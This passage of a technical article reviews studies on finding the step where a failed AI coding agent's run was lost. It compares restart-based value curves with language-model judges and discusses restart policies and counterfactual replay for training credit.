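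| Human annotator | 3 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 5 of 10 |

The four OpenAI models gave 188 answers, of which 162 named a step. Only seven named the decisive step, and the value did not fall at 107 of the 162 named steps. In the Matplotlib run, three of the models chose step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full, and o3 chose step 49, a test run that passed. By then the agent had almost no chance of success.

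A plausible explanation for these late answers is that the consequences of an error often look worse than the error itself, as Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* In one run from Who&When, an agent clicks on the wrong link at step 12 and then spends many steps trying to recover. A scorer that examines each step separately may pick one of those attempts as the error. Their method shifts blame from a bad-looking step to the earlier steps that a language model attends to when reading it. With a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, it found the marked step in 48% of the short logs and 34% of the long ones, without training on step labels.

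The newest judges more often chose steps that were too early. Shen and colleagues had also mixed in ten successful runs, and GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra marked an error in eight of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5 and three for o3. Claude Opus 5.5 marked an error in none of them and the human annotator in one, but being careful with successful runs didn't help either of them find the drop in failed ones.

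Some of this mismatch is expected, because most steps change the value very little. A typical run in the study had 75 steps and lost 0.50 in total, an average of less than 0.01 per step. With 16 continuations on each side of a step, a harmless step at a value near 0.5 shows no measured drop 57% of the time, and a step that lowers the true value from 0.5 to 0.3 shows none about one time in six. The judges also did better than chance. The two GPT-6 models came within three steps of the decisive step in about a third of the runs. On average, 16% of a run's total loss fell within one step of their answer, compared with 4% for a randomly chosen step and 14% for the human annotator's choice.

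### Were the judges looking for something else?

A judge asked for the earliest error arguably has no reason to name the step where the value drops most. In the five-step example, the first false statement barely lowers the value. A successful run can also contain a real error that the agent later repaired, so marking an error there isn't always a false alarm. The curves may therefore show that making an error is different from losing the run, rather than that the judges read the runs badly.

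The judges' instructions weaken this reply, though, because they defined an error as a wrong thought or action that also "directly contributes to a wrong outcome" or prevents a correct solution. This definition excludes errors that the agent repaired in a successful run and steps that left the chance of success unchanged. The instructions also specified a "state-changing" thought or action, which discourages a judge from naming a step such as a file search, and most decisive steps were of that kind. The judges therefore had to find a step that was both visibly wrong and a cause of failure, and many runs may not contain one.

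A difference in target is less able to explain why the judges disagreed with each other, because they all had the same instructions. GPT-5.5 and o3 gave the same answer for 21 of the 57 runs, which included successful ones. GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with both of them on only three runs. The two GPT-6 models agreed on 52, but they are closely related, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right. Claude Opus 5.5 and the human annotator agreed on half of the 30 failed runs they both judged.

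A benchmark that scores judges by their agreement with other judges can therefore favor judges that are worse at finding where a run was lost. Shen and colleagues ranked nine ways of picking a step, both by agreement with other judges' labels and by the share of the loss near the chosen step. GPT-6 Luna, a small model, ranked first on agreement but fourth on share of the loss.

### How well do restarts locate the decisive step?

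The measured curves are also uncertain. To estimate how uncertain, Shen and colleagues treated each fitted curve as the truth, simulated new continuations from it and reran their search. Even with the full schedule, the search found the exact decisive step in only 28% of these simulated repeats and came within three steps in 47%. It found the exact step more often on cliffs (39%) than on erosions (22%), where several drops are similar in size. In the real study, only 13 of the 47 decisive steps had at least 32 continuations on both sides.

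This uncertainty lowers any judge's score, but not enough to explain how poorly the four judges did. If the reference step is right about 28% of the time, a perfect judge would still match it in roughly 53 of 188 answers, and the four judges matched it in seven. Their answers also didn't make the search more efficient. When the simulated search began at GPT-6.1 Sol's answer, it confirmed a drop of at least 0.25 there in only 40 of 940 attempts.

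The step limit also shapes the curves, since the value depends on how many steps are left. Of the continuations, 31% used up their remaining steps. When Shen and colleagues rescreened ten runs with a full 100 steps for every continuation, the decisive step stayed within three steps of its old position in six runs and moved later in four. An early mistake that wastes time can thus show up as a late loss of value, or cause no loss when the agent has more time. Leaving out the runs that had originally reached the limit did not change the results for the judges much.

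The pattern was similar with a second, weaker agent, which used Qwen3.5-9B and solved 34% of its attempts. Of its 60 failures, 20 were cliffs and 40 were erosions. The value did not fall at 63% of the steps judges marked, and 14 of 240 answers named the decisive step. But 58% of this agent's continuations ran out of steps, so its curves reflect the step limit more and its reasoning less. The two agents also shared a model family, software and benchmark, and the four main judges came from one company.

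### What a restart gains

A value curve can have a practical use even if it doesn't identify a single cause. When a run is going badly, it may be better to abandon it and start over with the steps that remain. Let R(b) be the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds within b steps. Shen and colleagues define the *restart point* as the first step t at which

R(100 − t) − V(hₜ) ≥ 0.10

The paper estimates what would happen if an agent restarted at this point or at others. The last column covers all runs of the affected tasks, including those that would have succeeded anyway.

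| Restart at | Success on the failed runs | Success on all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.44 |
| Measured restart point | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Decisive step | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Point of no return | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol's answer | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| GPT-6 Astra's answer | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.5's answer | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| o3's answer | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Step 10, always | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Restarting at the measured point raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at the point any judge chose lowered it. But the comparison depends heavily on assumptions about how often each method would interrupt a run that was going to succeed. Shen and colleagues measured curves only for failed runs, so they assumed that a controller using measured values would never do this. They assumed that a judge would do it as often as it had marked errors in the ten successful runs they tested.

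On the failed runs alone, restarting at the points the GPT-6 judges chose did slightly better than restarting at the measured point. Always restarting at step 10 did better still, because an early restart leaves more time. So the judges did worse overall largely because they raised false alarms on successful runs. The table is good evidence that those false alarms do considerable harm, but weaker evidence that the measured points are better places to restart a run known to be failing.

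Shen and colleagues also ran eight restarts for each of the 30 runs with a restart point. These succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. In 13 of the runs the restart point was step 0, where restarting and continuing are the same thing, so any apparent advantage is noise. Restarts of these runs succeeded 26% of the time, compared with an estimated 27% for continuing. In the other 17 runs, restarts succeeded 49% of the time, compared with an estimated 25% for continuing. Choosing points with low estimates probably exaggerates this gap, but it is large enough to suggest that many of these runs really had gone wrong.

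### Combining a few replays with a learned predictor

Running hundreds of continuations per failure is practical in a study but takes too much compute for routine training. One way to use less is to have a trained network estimate the credit for every decision, then check a random sample of its estimates by replay. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, with agents that answer questions by searching and reading documents. A replay returns to the moment before a decision and finishes the run twice, once with the original action and once with an alternative. The difference between the two final scores, D, is a noisy measurement of what the decision was worth.

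If d is the predicted credit and q is the probability of checking the decision, the corrected credit is

d + (D − d)/q for a checked decision, and d for an unchecked one

Dividing by q makes each check also count for similar decisions that went unchecked. The average is therefore right even if the predictor is poor, as long as the predictor stays fixed while the replays come in. But the corrected credit for a single decision can fall outside the possible range. Suppose the predicted credit is 0.10, the chance of a check, q, is 0.25, and the original action fails where the alternative succeeds, so D is −1. The corrected credit is then 0.10 − 1.10/0.25 = −4.30, although the lowest possible credit is −1.

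Meng and colleagues tested the credits in a small artificial environment where they could compute the exact values by listing every possible future. Across 2,000 decisions, the predictor's typical error was 0.116, and the replays reduced it to 0.067. They interpret this to mean that the predictor sets the rough scale of the credits while the replays determine how the decisions rank. That gives the learned predictor a modest role, since finding a failure depends on the ranking.

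The corrected credits helped training. On two sets of questions that require linking several documents, the trained agent gave a right answer with complete evidence 56.71% and 36.82% of the time. These rates were 4.19 and 3.86 points higher than with a comparison method that had the same access to replays but used them to fit a score rather than correct one.

In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used replays without a predictor to train a 14-billion-parameter coding agent. At up to four steps per run, they restored the files, had the agent take a different action and let it finish once. The original step's credit was the original run's reward minus the alternative run's reward. Other steps received ordinary GRPO-style credit.

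In a failed run, this credit is −1 if the alternative succeeds and 0 if it fails. A harmless step from which the agent succeeds half the time therefore has a 50% chance of getting a credit of −1. As with critics, such errors can average out in training but not in the explanation of a single failure.

The agent trained with replays solved 41.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. An agent trained with GRPO for the same length of time on the same hardware solved 36.7%, so the replay method did better even though the replays took up some of its training time. When both methods used the same number of original runs, the replay method took 321 hours of computation on H100 processors and GRPO took 188.

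Li and colleagues choose four steps to replay, favouring those where the agent was uncertain and giving extra weight to commands and edits but not to file reads. In the runs that Shen and colleagues measured, most of the decisive steps were reads. Many of Li and colleagues' replays may therefore start after the agent has already settled on a wrong idea. However, the two studies used different agents and tasks, and nobody has compared the replayed steps with the decisive ones.

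Replays can also produce labels for training a judge. *AgenTracer* describes training an 8-billion-parameter judge, which served as the main comparison for progress advantage, on labels from replays with changed actions and from planted faults. This method uses replays only to create the training data, so the finished judge can assess a new failure without them. Jin and colleagues list its step accuracy on Who&When as 37% on the short logs and 21% on the long ones.
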